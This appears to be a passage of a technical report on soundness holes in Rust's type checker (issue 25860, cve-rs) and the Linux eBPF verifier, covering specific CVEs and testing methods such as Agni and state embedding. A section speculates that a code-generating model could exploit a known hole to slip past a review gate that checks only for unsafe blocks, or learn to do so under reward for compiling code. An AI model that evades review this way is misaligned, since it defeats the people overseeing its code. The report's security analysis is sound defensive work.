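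The new solver has taken years. An earlier attempt called Chalk, begun in 2015, translated Rust's type rules into a logic program and might have given rustc both a solver and a formal model. The developers decided not to add it to the compiler, partly because its error messages were worse than the existing ones. They have worked on the present solver since the end of 2022, according to the Rust Project's *Stabilize the next-generation trait solver*. In December 2024, they were about to release it for one narrow task, checking that implementations of a trait do not overlap, but the Rust Blog's *Rustc Trait System Refactor Initiative Update* (2024) still described a first trial on the public crates as a future step.

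On 21 August 2026 the developers made the next-generation trait solver the default in nightly, the daily test version of the compiler. *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly* (lcnr, 2026) calls this the largest single change to rustc since its first release. The new solver fixes more than 200 known issues, but fixing the remaining soundness holes has to wait until the old solver is removed. *Rust Versions* (releases.rs) shows that a proposal to make the new solver standard was in its final comment period by 20 October. The stable compiler was then at version 1.99.1.

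Much of the delay is due to compatibility. The Rust Project says that the holes stay open because naive fixes break safe and valid patterns. Ignoring implied bounds, for example, would be a crude fix for 25860 that rejected a great deal of correct code. Even the new solver causes what lcnr calls a "non-trivial amount of breakage", including in bevy and minijinja, two widely used crates. The developers want to warn programmers before they start rejecting code, but rustc can currently issue only errors for violations of lifetime rules, so they have to build the warning system first. Speed was also an obstacle, because the new solver was quadratically or even exponentially slower than the old one on some code. The developers spent most of the last few weeks before the announcement making it faster. As part of that work, Rémy Rakic compared the two solvers on the 20,000 most popular crates, and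 nearly all of those tested compiled at about the same speed with either.

Few people can do this work. Lcnr owns all six remaining tasks on the solver, sharing one with Niko Matsakis. Anonymous sponsors pay for the core work, but no one has funded the Rust Project's request for money to speed it up. Issue 25860 itself has only medium priority.

The last step on the roadmap is a formal specification of what the solver should do. Without one, a test can show that the compiler's behaviour has changed, but it often can't show whether the old or the new behaviour is correct. Researchers on the RustBelt project have already proved soundness for a core fragment of Rust, but their proof, like those about fragments of Java, doesn't cover the full language or rustc's code.

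### Whether a compiler hole is a vulnerability

The usual response to cve-rs on Rust's forums is that rustc was never meant to be a sandbox. In *Bug still unresolved since 2015 (cve-rs)?!*, a participant contrasts code from "the enemy's spy agency" with code that a programmer wrote six months ago and believed was bug-free. Rust's checks are for the second case. A contributor to *Soundness Concern*, another thread, notes that `std::process::Command`, which starts other programs, is safe Rust. Creating a file is also safe Rust. A hostile program can therefore do a lot of damage while obeying every memory-safety rule, and fixing issue 25860 would not change that.

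A hostile crate may be able to attack before anyone runs the finished program, because crates can include a build script that runs on the developer's machine during compilation. Real attackers appear to prefer routes like these. An attacker who can publish a new version of a crate that thousands of projects use does not need to exploit the compiler's handling of contravariance. In September 2026 the Rust Blog warned of a campaign against the owners of popular crates, in which attackers set up video calls about a job or a contract and then get the victim to install malware. Similar attacks had briefly compromised the crate arrayref in August.

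This argument is convincing for ordinary hosts. If a program's author can already open files and start processes, a soundness hole gives them little new power, and the host needs a process boundary or something similar anyway.

The forum's argument is weaker as a reason to leave the hole open. The people in these threads are mostly speaking for themselves, and the Rust Project is officially more concerned. Its roadmap says that the known holes have rarely if ever affected production systems, but that if they stay open, one of them "is likely to be the basis for a Rust exploit". The project aims to fix all of them, however obscure. This is compatible with the forum's position, because a hole that adds little for an attacker who already controls a program can still be a flaw that the language's developers ought to fix.

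Programmers seem unlikely to trigger issue 25860 by accident, though the evidence is thin. A program has to combine nested references, implied bounds, a conversion and contravariant lifetimes, and participants in *Soundness Concern* know of no one who has done this by mistake. One participant concludes that the hole has no effect on real code, but another points out that nobody can be sure, because rustc would already be using a reliable detector if one existed. The comparable claim about Java has better evidence, because Bierhoff searched Google's code for that hole.

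### Where the easier routes are closed

Some systems deliberately close the easier routes of attack and leave the compiler as the only barrier, so the existence of easier routes elsewhere is no reason to dismiss a soundness bug in them. Theseus, an experimental operating system written in Rust, uses the language's safety rules to provide isolation that other systems get from hardware. Microsoft's Singularity and Midori projects explored a similar design. Hardware isolation keeps each program in a separate region of memory. With language-based isolation, components can share memory, and only the compiler prevents one component from accessing another's data, by rejecting code that would do so.

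The forum thread about cve-rs describes what such a host would have to do. It would accept only source code and compile it itself with unsafe blocks forbidden. The standard library lets any function open a file, so the host would replace it with one in which code can affect the outside world only through objects the host gives it. This approach is called capability security, and the cap_std library applies it to Rust's file and network functions. To close the routes described above, the host would also have to refuse build scripts and block access to `/proc/self/mem`. A hostile component would then be unable to open files or start processes, and exploiting a hole in the lifetime rules may be its best remaining attack.

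Issue 25860 is clearly a vulnerability for this sort of host, but such hosts are rare. One participant in the thread wrote that the design "hangs a lot of weight" on a compiler without soundness bugs, and knew of no system in current use that depended on an ahead-of-time compiler in this way. Web browsers depend on something similar, but their compilers translate code as it runs.

A company might let language models write most of its Rust and have people review only the changes that contain `unsafe`. This policy is reasonable if the concern is honest mistakes, which Rust's checks are meant to catch. It is inadequate if the company doesn't assume the model is honest, even without a soundness bug, because safe Rust can delete files and start other programs.

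A second search could flag calls that touch files, processes or the network, but code that misuses the lifetime rules would pass both searches because it contains no unsafe block and no suspicious call. A human reader might still notice it. One participant in *Soundness Concern* has the impression that such code is "usually not very subtle", because it involves strange-looking types. But the gate was meant to spare people from reading that code, and odd types are easier to overlook in a large change full of complicated generic code.

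The generator would not have to discover this bug to exploit it. The bug report has included short demonstration programs since 2015, and cve-rs packages the exploit as a library. Any model trained on public code and discussion has probably seen both. The bug's existence therefore doesn't show whether AI systems can find new ones, but a host has to worry about known bugs even if the generator is bad at finding bugs itself.

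A generator might also have more use for this hole than for the one in Java, which achieves little that an ordinary cast doesn't. The Rust compiler often rejects programs for lifetime errors, and a function that makes any reference count as long-lived would silence many of them. A model rewarded for code that compiles without unsafe blocks could learn to use such a function without any hostile intent. This is speculation, and a capable model usually has legitimate alternatives, such as copying the data or letting the program count references at run time.

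Hosts can catch some of these programs by running them. Miri, a Rust interpreter that looks for undefined behaviour, reports a dangling reference when a test uses one, and AddressSanitizer, a compiler option, reports the use of freed memory. Both tools examine only what happens during a run. They would probably expose a model that used the trick to get past a lifetime error in tested code, but an author who expected the tests could write the program so that they never trigger the use of the bad reference.

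## Security vulnerabilities in the Linux eBPF verifier

The Linux kernel relies on a verifier as its only protection against hostile eBPF programs, whereas few hosts rely on the type checkers of Java or Rust in this way. Once the verifier accepts an application's eBPF program, the program runs with access to all of the kernel's memory. *CVE-2020-8835* (Paul, 2020) describes a program that the verifier should have rejected, which gave an ordinary user root access and therefore control of the whole machine. The security researcher Manfred Paul won $30,000 with it at the hacking contest Pwn2Own.

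### How the verifier analyses a program

eBPF stands for extended Berkeley Packet Filter. It was originally designed to filter packets, but *Formal Verification of the Linux Kernel eBPF Verifier Range Analysis* (Bhat and Shacham, 2022) lists security monitoring, troubleshooting and performance measurement among its current uses, and Google, Netflix and Cloudflare among its users.

An eBPF program is a list of simple instructions that work on ten 64-bit storage slots called registers. The application that loads the program chooses an event that will start it, such as the arrival of a network packet. The verifier examines the program once, when it is loaded. A just-in-time compiler then usually translates it into machine code, which runs inside the kernel with no further sandboxing. Testing every risky operation while the program runs would be simpler, but Bhat and Shacham say it would make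 programs unacceptably slow.

Unlike proof-carrying code, an eBPF program arrives without a proof, so the verifier itself must determine whether the program is safe. This takes far more code than Necula and Lee's five-page proof checker. The verifier in version 6.11 of the kernel has more than 22,000 lines. According to *SoK*, a survey of memory safety in eBPF by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, that is eleven times the size of the first version.

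The verifier simulates the program, tracking a description of each register's possible contents instead of an actual value. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* gives the rules. A program can't read a register before something has written to it. If a register holds a pointer (a memory address), the verifier records what it points to. If a program adds two pointers, the verifier treats the sum as a plain number, which the program can't use as an address.

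Programs may add a number to a pointer, for instance to reach entry *i* of a table. The verifier must then prove that the result stays inside the table. It does this with range analysis, which computes the values each register can hold. If the table has ten entries, *i* must be between 0 and 9. A program can help establish this by testing *i* first. If it tests whether *i* is greater than 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on the branch where the test is true and a maximum of 8 on the other branch.

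A register whose bits are all ones represents −1 if the program treats it as signed and 2⁶⁴ − 1 if it treats it as unsigned, so the verifier tracks both a signed and an unsigned range for every register.

The verifier also tracks individual bits. When a program reads one byte from memory into a register, the verifier records the top 56 bits as 0 and the bottom eight as unknown. If the program then applies a bitwise OR with 64 to the register, the seventh bit from the right must be 1. If it next adds 1, a carry could run through all eight bits and into the ninth, so the verifier must treat the lowest nine bits as unknown.

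The verifier can use each kind of information about a value to refine the others. For example, if every bit except the last three is known to be 0, the unsigned maximum is at most 7. When an operation is too hard to analyse, the verifier can fall back on the widest possible range, which is always sound but makes it reject correct programs. To make it accept more programs, its developers have to write code for special cases of machine arithmetic, and Bhat and Shacham identify these cases as where bugs enter unnoticed.

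### Path pruning

Range analysis depends on the path a program takes, and the number of paths can double at every branch. Twenty two-way branches in a row give 2²⁰ (1,048,576) paths. The verifier stops after processing one million instructions, counting repeats, so it can't examine every path of a large program separately.

It saves work by pruning, which means skipping a path that an earlier analysis already covers. When the verifier reaches an instruction it has seen before, it compares the current description of the registers and stack with the descriptions it has stored for that instruction:

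current state ⊆ an earlier state from which the verifier found everything safe ⇒ skip the rest of this path

If the rest of the program is safe for every *i* between 0 and 9, it is also safe for every *i* between 3 and 5. The rule is sound as long as the comparison accounts for everything that affects safety.

Comparing every part of two states would prevent most pruning, because states often differ in irrelevant ways. Developers have therefore made the comparison ignore more information over time. *Making Sense of State Pruning* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) dates the first version of pruning to September 2014, three days after the verifier itself. In 2017, kernel developer Edward Cree's *bpf/verifier* made the comparison ignore registers that the program would not read again. This cut the analysis time for one large networking program from 1,768 to 234 milliseconds. Users benefit from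 such changes every time they load a program, but the information each change ignores must actually be irrelevant.

### Bounds cut down to 32 bits

Paul's Pwn2Own program exploited an error in range analysis, now known as CVE-2020-8835. Some eBPF instructions work only on the lower 32 bits of a register. At the time, the verifier kept bounds only for the full 64 bits, so it could infer little from tests of the lower half and rejected some correct programs. Developers added a function to infer more from these tests. It truncated the whole register's minimum and maximum to their lower 32 bits and treated the results as limits on the lower half.

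This works for small numbers. If a register holds something between 5 and 9, so does its lower half. But cutting a number down to 32 bits means keeping the remainder after division by 2³², and a range can run past the point where the remainder starts again from 0. Paul's example is a register with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 2³² + 1:

1 mod 2³² = 1

(2³² + 1) mod 2³² = 1

The function set both the minimum and maximum of the lower half to 1, so its value was treated as exactly 1. But the register's range, from 1 to 2³² + 1, allows every possible value of the lower half. For example, the register could hold 2, which has a lower half of 2. The mistake is like hearing that a train leaves between 1:05 and 2:05 and concluding that it leaves at five minutes past the hour.

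Once the verifier derives a false fact about a program, it can accept the program even if it is unsafe and the rest of the verifier works correctly. If the program adds to a pointer a number whose possible values the verifier has computed incorrectly, the pointer may leave its permitted region undetected. Kernel developers released a patch on 30 March 2020, and the faulty function was gone from the December 2021 version that Bhat and Shacham studied.

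In the Java case, the compiler followed written rules that were wrong. Separating the rules from their implementation is less useful for the eBPF verifier, because its rules are largely defined by its source code. Google's *Introducing a new way to buzz for eBPF vulnerabilities* (2023) reports that the properties a correct verifier should have "have proven difficult to understand by reading the source code alone".

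### Two errors in the replacement

After CVE-2020-8835, developers gave the verifier separate bounds for the lower 32 bits of every register. This required new code for every arithmetic operation and for every transfer of information between the 32-bit and 64-bit bounds, and Paul found two more vulnerabilities in that code.

CVE-2021-31440 is a bug in the verifier function that derives 32-bit bounds from 64-bit ones. Leong (2021) explains it in *CVE-2021-31440*, written for the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro that collects vulnerability reports. The function handled signed bounds correctly, carrying them over only if both the minimum and the maximum fitted into 32 bits. For unsigned bounds, it wrongly tested the minimum and maximum separately and carried over each one that fitted.

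Suppose a 64-bit register has a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 2³². The verifier recorded a minimum of 1 for the register's lower half because 1 fits in 32 bits, and left the lower half's maximum unchanged because 2³² does not. But the register could hold 2³², whose lower half is 0. The register's minimum applies to its lower half only if the maximum also fits in 32 bits.

Leong calls this "a very similar mistake" to the one from the year before. Developers had corrected the signed half of the function in December 2020 without noticing that the unsigned half needed the same correction. The bug affected kernels from version 5.7 onwards, and a patch was available by late May 2021. Paul demonstrated that a program could use it to escape from a container under Kubernetes, a system for running applications in separate compartments on shared machines. All containers on a machine use the same kernel,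 so a bug in the verifier can break the isolation between them.

The other vulnerability, CVE-2021-3490, involved the bitwise operations AND, OR and XOR. Cascardo (2021) announced that the verifier did not update the 32-bit bounds after these operations. According to *CVE-2021-3490*, an entry in the security company Wiz's database, the error arose when the lower halves of both operands were known constants. For instance, if they were 6 and 1, the result of AND would be 0, but the verifier would continue with the bounds of the 6. Paul, again working with the Zero Day Initiative, showed that a program could use the error to read and write kernel memory outside its own region.

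The change that added 32-bit bounds introduced the AND and OR forms of the bug in the first test release of Linux 5.7. A change meant to fix a different verifier failure introduced the XOR form in 5.10. *CVE-2021-3490* (2021), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records a fix in a test release of 5.13 and in updates to three older versions.

All three vulnerabilities come from attempts to make the verifier more precise. Developers added the function behind CVE-2020-8835 because the verifier was rejecting safe programs. A less precise analysis would have avoided the bug by not inferring bounds on the lower 32 bits from a 64-bit range, but it would have rejected more safe programs.

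### Paths wrongly skipped

CVE-2023-2163 was a bug in the verifier's pruning code. It dates from June 2019, when Alexei Starovoitov introduced precision tracking in a change to the kernel's source code, described in the commit message *bpf*. The verifier would now ignore the exact number in a register until a dangerous operation, such as pointer arithmetic, depended on it. It would then work backwards through the program and mark every register that had contributed to that number as precise. When the verifier compared two states, it treated unmarked numbers as equivalent, whatever their values.

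Starovoitov's precision tracking and the other changes in the same series greatly reduced the number of instructions the verifier had to process for some programs. For one networking program built with a new version of the compiler that produces eBPF code, the number fell from 166,729 to 22,629. At first, Starovoitov enabled precision tracking only for programs loaded by root.

The backward search is safe only if it finds every register that matters, and it overlooked comparisons. The Linux kernel's *bpf*, the message that accompanies the fix, traces the error in detail. Suppose a program continues only if *x* ≤ *y*, where both numbers are unsigned. If *y* is 0, *x* must also be 0, but if *y* is very large, the test barely limits *x*. What the verifier can infer about *x* therefore depends on *y*, even though no instruction copies *y* into *x* or adds the two together.

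In the failing case, the verifier first analysed a path with *y* equal to 0. It inferred that *x* was 0, found the later pointer arithmetic safe, and marked *x* as precise. It then backtracked past the comparison without marking *y*. Another path later reached the same comparison with a very large *y*. Because *y* was unmarked, the verifier treated its two values as equivalent and skipped the second path. On that path, *x* could be 1,024, and the pointer would leave its region.

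Daniel Borkmann and Andrii Nakryiko wrote the fix. If a comparison involves a marked register, the verifier now also marks the register on the other side. With more registers marked, fewer states count as equivalent, so the verifier prunes fewer paths.

Four Google researchers reported the vulnerability in 2023, almost four years after it entered the code. It was the first issue they found with Buzzer, a tool that generates about 35,000 eBPF programs a minute and submits them to the verifier. Buzzer runs the accepted programs in a real kernel, with extra code that detects unsafe behaviour. Any accepted program that misbehaves shows that the verifier is wrong, so the researchers didn't have to predict where its bugs might be. According to Tenable's *CVE-2023-2163* (2023), an attacker could use the vulnerability to read and write any kernel memory, gain privileges and escape from a container.

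A similar error became public in 2026. Some eBPF instructions change a value in memory and fetch the old value in one indivisible step, so the same register can supply an input and receive the result. Debian's *CVE-2026-43009* explains that the backward search treated these instructions as ordinary writes to memory, in which the register is only an input. If the old value came from the program's stack, the verifier failed to mark that place on the stack as precise. It could then treat two states as equivalent although they differed there, and skip a path it needed to examine.

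OSV's *CVE-2026-43009* (2026), published on 1 May, rates the vulnerability 7.8 out of 10 (high severity) and describes it as resolved. Under this rating, an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine but could then seriously compromise confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Two months earlier, a change to the Linux kernel (2026) had corrected another mistake in the same pruning code. The code relied on the assumption that the verifier could never mark a register as precise if the program would not read it again, which is false when the verifier has linked that register to another one. The developers didn't describe the mistake as a security hole, and a pruning error may only waste work or disturb the verifier's bookkeeping. But developers are still changing the pruning code. In March 2025 they replaced its method for finding registers that no longer matter, and that September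 they did the same for stack slots.

### Checks that were never there

The verifier can also accept an unsafe program because nobody wrote the necessary check. eBPF programs can call certain kernel functions, known as helpers, to do things they can't do themselves. Helpers mostly don't check their arguments, because the verifier is supposed to have checked them already. The verifier has a declaration of the kind of arguments each helper expects. For example, if a helper takes a block of memory and a size, the verifier confirms that the block is at least that large.

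Huang and colleagues describe CVE-2021-4204, in which the declarations of two helper functions specified a pointer to a block of memory but not the block's size. Without a size, the verifier skipped the bounds check instead of rejecting the program, so a program could pass a pointer outside the block.

A survey of 85 automatically generated bug reports and 17 CVEs from 2024 sorted the weaknesses into unsound checks, missing checks and checks with too narrow a scope. The survey uses the term "incomplete" for a verifier with missing checks, but by this report's definitions all three are soundness failures, because each allows the verifier to accept a program that can corrupt memory. When a check's scope is too narrow, the eBPF program may break none of the verifier's rules, and the fault appears inside a helper that the verifier never analyses. Such a case could also count as a failure of the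 system around the verifier.

The security of eBPF depends on the just-in-time compiler and the processor as well as the verifier. Bhat and Shacham mention that the first demonstrated attack using Spectre, a flaw in how processors guess which instructions to run next, relied on the eBPF compiler. A program in such an attack could satisfy every rule about memory and still reveal secrets.

### Restricting who can load programs

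When Paul entered Pwn2Own, any user of an ordinary Linux system could load certain kinds of eBPF program. Users had been able to do this since kernel version 4.4, although the manual page still listed it as restricted to administrators. An attacker with any account, or control of any application, could therefore submit programs to the verifier.

Linux 5.8, released in August 2020, introduced a separate permission for eBPF, CAP_BPF. Before that, a service needed much wider administrative powers to load restricted kinds of eBPF program. In November 2021, developers changed the kernel's default setting to stop users without special permission from loading eBPF programs. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2023-2163*, the company's standard kernel has the same restriction, and an attacker would need root or a similar administrative permission to exploit the pruning bug there.

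Restricting who can load eBPF programs is the most effective response so far, because fewer people can reach the verifier, including those who know of unreported holes. The restriction also implies that the verifier alone isn't enough. The verifier was originally supposed to let the kernel safely run a program from anyone. Under the restriction, the kernel runs programs only from users who are already partly trusted, and the verifier serves mainly to catch their mistakes.

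Huang and colleagues point out that restricting unprivileged loading makes eBPF less flexible and less portable, and that some vendors still depend on unprivileged loading. Administrators can turn it back on. The restriction also does not stop an attacker who takes over a service with permission to load eBPF programs. Even if that service has no other special privileges, the attacker can gain full control by exploiting a verifier bug.

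Restricting eBPF to privileged users also does little to help when the person who loads a program didn't write it. Suppose an administrator asks a language model to write a monitoring tool in eBPF and loads the result without reading it. The model has no account on the machine, but the restriction doesn't block its code because a privileged user is loading it. Only the verifier can then prevent the code from gaining unsafe access to kernel memory.

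### Masking pointer arithmetic

Before Paul's first attack, kernel developers had already responded to a series of verifier bugs by adding a run-time check as a second defence. It applies when a program adds a number from a register to a pointer or subtracts one from it. The verifier calculates the largest amount that can safely be added or subtracted at that point and inserts six instructions before the operation. If the number is outside this limit, the instructions replace it with 0, so the program continues but the pointer doesn't move.

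Paul found that testing the actual number often failed to catch the verifier's errors about it, because the limit came from the same analysis it was supposed to back up. If the verifier calculated that a number was 1,000 but the table had room for 3,999, the limit was 3,999. The verifier then set each later limit as if the pointer had moved exactly the calculated distance, so a misjudged number could stay below every limit while the total error grew.

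Testing at run time is a sound idea, but this version did not check the pointer's actual position. Doing so would require the bounds of each region to be available at run time, and would come closer to the general run-time checks that eBPF's designers wanted to avoid. Even the limited version adds instructions to correct programs. It also requires the verifier to reject pointer arithmetic when it can't determine whether the offset is positive or negative, which rules out some correct programs.

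Huang and colleagues judge that complete run-time checks, like those in WebAssembly, a format for running untrusted code, are too slow for the most speed-sensitive uses of eBPF. They report that only 1.62% to 3.74% of the memory operations in the public eBPF programs they analysed could not be proved fully safe in advance. A system that checked only those operations at run time might be fast enough, but its builders would have to trust the analysis that cleared the rest.

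### How many holes remain

The people who found these vulnerabilities were looking for them and had incentives to do so. Paul entered a contest with a cash prize, and Google employs people to find such bugs before attackers do. Ordinary programs rarely expose these bugs, because a number whose bounds the verifier miscalculates usually stays within its proper range anyway.

There is less evidence of attacks by criminals. GCVE's *CVE-2023-2163* (2023), a database entry, includes a February 2025 assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA that recorded no exploitation of the vulnerability. EIP's *CVE-2023-2163*, a page that collects information from other databases, shows that the company VulnCheck added the vulnerability to a list of exploited vulnerabilities in September 2025, but gives no details of any attack. Neither entry is enough to support a strong conclusion. The demonstrations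 by Paul and Google are better evidence that the verifier's vulnerabilities are usable.

The number of known bugs has grown quickly. Huang and colleagues count 46 CVEs for the verifier from 2024. Syzbot, an automatic testing service for the kernel, had reported 325 memory errors in the eBPF subsystem since January 2016. More than half of those dated from 2023 or later, and 45 had not been fixed.

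These counts can't be used to estimate how many bugs remain. Syzbot's total covers the whole subsystem, so it includes faults in helpers and other code that the verifier doesn't analyse. Not every memory error is useful to an attacker, and the number of CVEs depends on how readily developers assign them. A rising total might mean that the verifier is getting worse as it grows, or that more people are testing it with better tools.

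At least one comparison suggests that different searches find different verifier bugs, so more than a few may remain. Simon Scannell, later one of four people credited with CVE-2023-2163, built a tool that tested range analysis with random programs. Bhat and Shacham report that it found a typing error in the code for bitwise OR, CVE-2020-27194. It missed the bug later listed as CVE-2021-31440, which was also in the kernel version he tested. Bhat and Shacham think random testing has trouble with functions like the one containing this bug because programs can call them only through other operations that obscure the result.

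Bhat and Shacham also traced how long some errors in range analysis lasted. One that developers acknowledged as a security problem lasted 14 months, and another that they did not acknowledge as one lasted two months. These figures cover only bugs that were found, so they are weak evidence of how long undiscovered bugs last.

The eBPF verifier changes so fast that Bhat and Shacham expect a single large proof of its correctness to be obsolete almost immediately. Later efforts to examine it more thoroughly face the same difficulty. These include the proof tool Agni, a testing method called state embedding, and an audit by the security firm NCC Group.

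## Systematic testing and verification of checkers

When a checker wrongly accepts a program, usually nothing visible happens. Testing a checker on thousands of programs therefore requires an oracle, an automatic way to tell whether the checker's answer was right. The choice of oracle largely determines which soundness holes the tests can find.

### Proofs about range analysis

Agni, a tool from Rutgers University, uses a mathematical definition of soundness as its oracle. Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues, in *Verifying the Verifier*, applied it to the eBPF verifier's range analysis, which keeps five descriptions of every number: signed and unsigned ranges at 64 and 32 bits, plus the bits whose values it knows. For an instruction with two inputs, such as addition, the definition is roughly this:

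*x*₁ ∈ *a*₁ and *x*₂ ∈ *a*₂ ⇒ *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∈ *g*(*a*₁, *a*₂)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the actual inputs, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the verifier's descriptions of them, *f* computes the instruction's result, and *g* computes the verifier's description of that result. If the inputs fit their descriptions, the result must fit its description too.

Agni extracts *g* from the kernel's C code automatically, because handwritten formulas would be error-prone and would go out of date when the code changed. The translation is manageable because this part of the verifier has no loops or recursion. Agni then passes the formula to Z3, an SMT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, in this case a counterexample to soundness. If Z3 proves that none exists, the operation is sound for every possible input, which testing could not establish for 64-bit numbers.

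Every kernel version failed at first, including 5.19, the newest at the time. The failures in 5.19 came from six operations, the 32-bit and 64-bit forms of AND, OR and XOR. But the inputs that cause these failures never occur in a real program, because each operation takes its inputs from the results of earlier ones, and every operation in the verifier ends with a shared step that reconciles the five descriptions. When Vishwanathan and colleagues restricted the definition to inputs that can occur, versions 5.13 to 5.19 passed, while the earlier ones, back to 4.14, still failed.

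For each remaining failure, Agni tried to construct a short eBPF program in which a real value falls outside the verifier's description. It succeeded in about 97% of cases with three instructions or fewer. Of the failures, 27 were previously unknown. They had been in released kernels, and kernel developers had since removed all of them through unrelated patches without noticing them.

Developers soon made the shared step more complicated, and from Linux 6.4 onwards Agni ran for weeks without finishing the proofs. The obvious remedy was to prove the shared step and each operation separately, but a separate proof could not count on the shared step to correct the six flawed operations. *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier of the Linux Kernel* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues) traced the flaw to code that copied unsigned bounds into signed ones. If an unsigned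 range runs from below 2⁶³ to above it, its maximum becomes negative when the verifier reads it as signed, so the minimum ends up larger than the maximum.

After kernel developers accepted a patch, Agni could check kernel version 6.8 in under 30 minutes, while version 5.19 had taken about 36 hours. A few kernel developers now run Agni on their own changes.

A proof also stops applying when somebody replaces the code. Agni can't handle 64-bit multiplication because Z3 times out, so Vishwanathan and colleagues checked multiplication only for 8-bit numbers. They had separately proved that a multiplication routine for known bits is sound, and Linux adopted that routine in version 5.14. According to *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026), a newer routine replaced it in Linux 6.18, so users of current kernels need a new proof.

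### What those proofs leave uncovered

Agni's definition covers one instruction at a time. It guarantees that if the verifier analyses an instruction, the resulting description contains the real result. It doesn't cover paths that the verifier wrongly prunes, even if the verifier would have handled their arithmetic correctly.

This happened in kernels that Agni had certified. Sisto (2025) lists the versions affected by an error in path pruning, evidently CVE-2023-2163. One affected series runs from 5.11 to 5.15.109, which includes 5.13 and 5.14, whose range analysis Agni proved sound. The proof does not cover pruning, so it did not rule out this error.

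Agni's proof also excludes the just-in-time compiler, because Agni checks the verifier's calculations against what each eBPF instruction is supposed to do, not against the machine code the processor runs. If the compiler translates an instruction wrongly, the program can compute a value that the verifier correctly ruled out. Other researchers built Jitterbug to verify the compiler.

Range analysis made up roughly 2,100 lines of the verifier in version 5.19, about a tenth of its code. Even for those lines, the proof relies on the correctness of LLVM (the compiler framework Agni uses to read the C code), Z3, and Agni's translation of the code into formulas.

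### State embedding

Random testing can cover the whole verifier, but most programs that it wrongly accepts look harmless. In *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, Sun and Su (2024) describe a program that stores −1 in a 64-bit slot on the stack. One line of the verifier first converted the number to an unsigned 32-bit type, which lost the sign, so the verifier recorded 4,294,967,295. The program did nothing dangerous with the number, so a tester who ran it would have seen nothing wrong.

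Sun and Su's method, state embedding, makes the verifier reveal such errors itself:

1. Generate a random program that takes no input, so that every run is the same, and keep it if the verifier accepts it.
2. Run the program and record what the registers actually contain in each basic block, a stretch of code with no branches inside it.
3. Add instructions that combine those registers into one spare register by simple arithmetic. The recorded values determine the result, which we can call *N*.
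4. Add a final test. If the spare register equals *N*, the program writes to a read-only register, which the verifier always forbids.
5. Submit the altered program to the verifier.

The spare register does reach *N*, so a sound verifier must treat that value as possible, follow the branch to the forbidden instruction and reject the program. A verifier that accepts the program has ruled out a value that occurred. In the example with the lost sign, the spare register contained −1, but the verifier calculated that it could only contain 0.

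The test requires no specification of how the verifier should work, so it remains usable when developers rewrite the verifier's code. In one month on a 64-core server, it exposed 12 soundness bugs and three completeness bugs, all previously unknown. Six of the 15 were in range analysis, three in checks on memory access, two in pruning, two in the analysis of a program's branches and loops, and two elsewhere. The pruning bugs could let the verifier accept a program that never ends. Two of the 15 bugs let a user with limited eBPF permissions take full control of the machine, and one of those had been in the kernel for four years.

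State embedding can test only programs that the verifier accepts, and it misses bugs in parts of the verifier that its generated programs don't reach. It checks registers rather than all of memory, so it detects an error about memory only if that error later affects a register. The added arithmetic can also hide a discrepancy by chance, although repeated testing reduces this problem. Each program takes no input, so the method tests one real execution at a time, whereas Agni's formula covers all inputs to an operation.

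Sun and Su report finding range-analysis bugs in the same kernel version that Agni had verified as sound, and they attribute the discrepancy to incomplete formulas. In one of the six range-analysis bugs, a program compared a register with a constant outside the register's range, and the verifier then treated another number as certainly 0 when it was 1. Agni's result therefore means that the code satisfies Agni's formulas, which may not describe everything that range analysis does. This is a specification gap, like the one in the published proofs about fragments of Java.

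Sun and Su found no bugs in the verifier's file for arithmetic on known bits, for which other researchers had complete proofs. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the proofs kept bugs out. The file has about 200 lines, and with 12 soundness bugs spread over some 20,000 lines, a search would be unlikely to find one there even without the proofs.

### Audits and formalisation

Human reviewers can notice problems that no automatic oracle checks for. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the verifier's code for the eBPF Foundation in 2024 and reported a flaw that could let a privileged attacker access kernel memory. Another firm, STAR Labs, later examined the just-in-time compilers and the assumptions they share with the verifier. Mulligan, in *Strengthening eBPF Security*, reports that this assessment produced 14 findings, eight of them high-risk. They include ways to bypass the verifier,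 leaks of memory contents and pointers, and a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of events) that can corrupt memory.

STAR Labs found no vulnerability solely in the compilers for any of three processor families. Mulligan, a board member of the foundation that ran the project, calls this encouraging but acknowledges that security depends at least as much on the verifier. An audit gives no guarantee about code the reviewers misread or didn't have time to check. The 14 findings also mix soundness holes with other faults, such as one that could only cause a denial of service.

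Writing a precise specification of a checker can also expose its bugs. *Keel* (2026) concerns an extension that brings proof-carrying code back to eBPF. If the ordinary verifier can't establish that a program is safe, the user may supply a proof, which a small checker inside the kernel examines. While formalising that checker, Keel's developers unexpectedly found 13 unknown bugs, some of which could let an attacker forge a proof of a false claim and get an unsafe program accepted. The checker was simpler than the verifier, but it was also much newer and had received less scrutiny, so moving the work to it did not by itself make the check sound.

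### Type checkers and SMT solvers

People who test type checkers often generate programs that they already know the checker should accept or reject. In *Finding Typing Compiler Bugs*, Chaliasos, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2022) started with well-typed programs. They either deleted type annotations that the compiler should be able to infer, which should leave the program valid, or replaced a type with an incompatible one, which the compiler should reject. Over nine months, this exposed 156 bugs in compilers for the JVM languages Java, Kotlin and Groovy.

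*API-Driven Program Synthesis for Testing Static Typing Implementations* (Sotiropoulos, Chaliasos and Su, 2024) found 84 more bugs in compilers for Scala, Kotlin and Groovy by generating programs that use existing libraries in unusual combinations. The totals for the JVM languages include crashes and rejections of valid programs, so they are not counts of soundness holes. For Rust, *Fuzzing the Rust Typechecker Using CLP* (Dewey, Roesch and Hardekopf, 2015) expressed the type rules as logical constraints and used a solver to generate programs from them.

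A test generator that derives its expected results from the language's rules can find compilers that break those rules, but not faults in the rules themselves. Amin and Tate's Java program is legal, so acceptance by the compiler would count as the correct result. To expose the soundness hole it exploits, a tester would have to run the accepted programs and look for type errors that the rules were supposed to prevent. O'Callahan suggests that fuzzing could have found the hole, but it would have needed this run-time check as well as enough generated programs.

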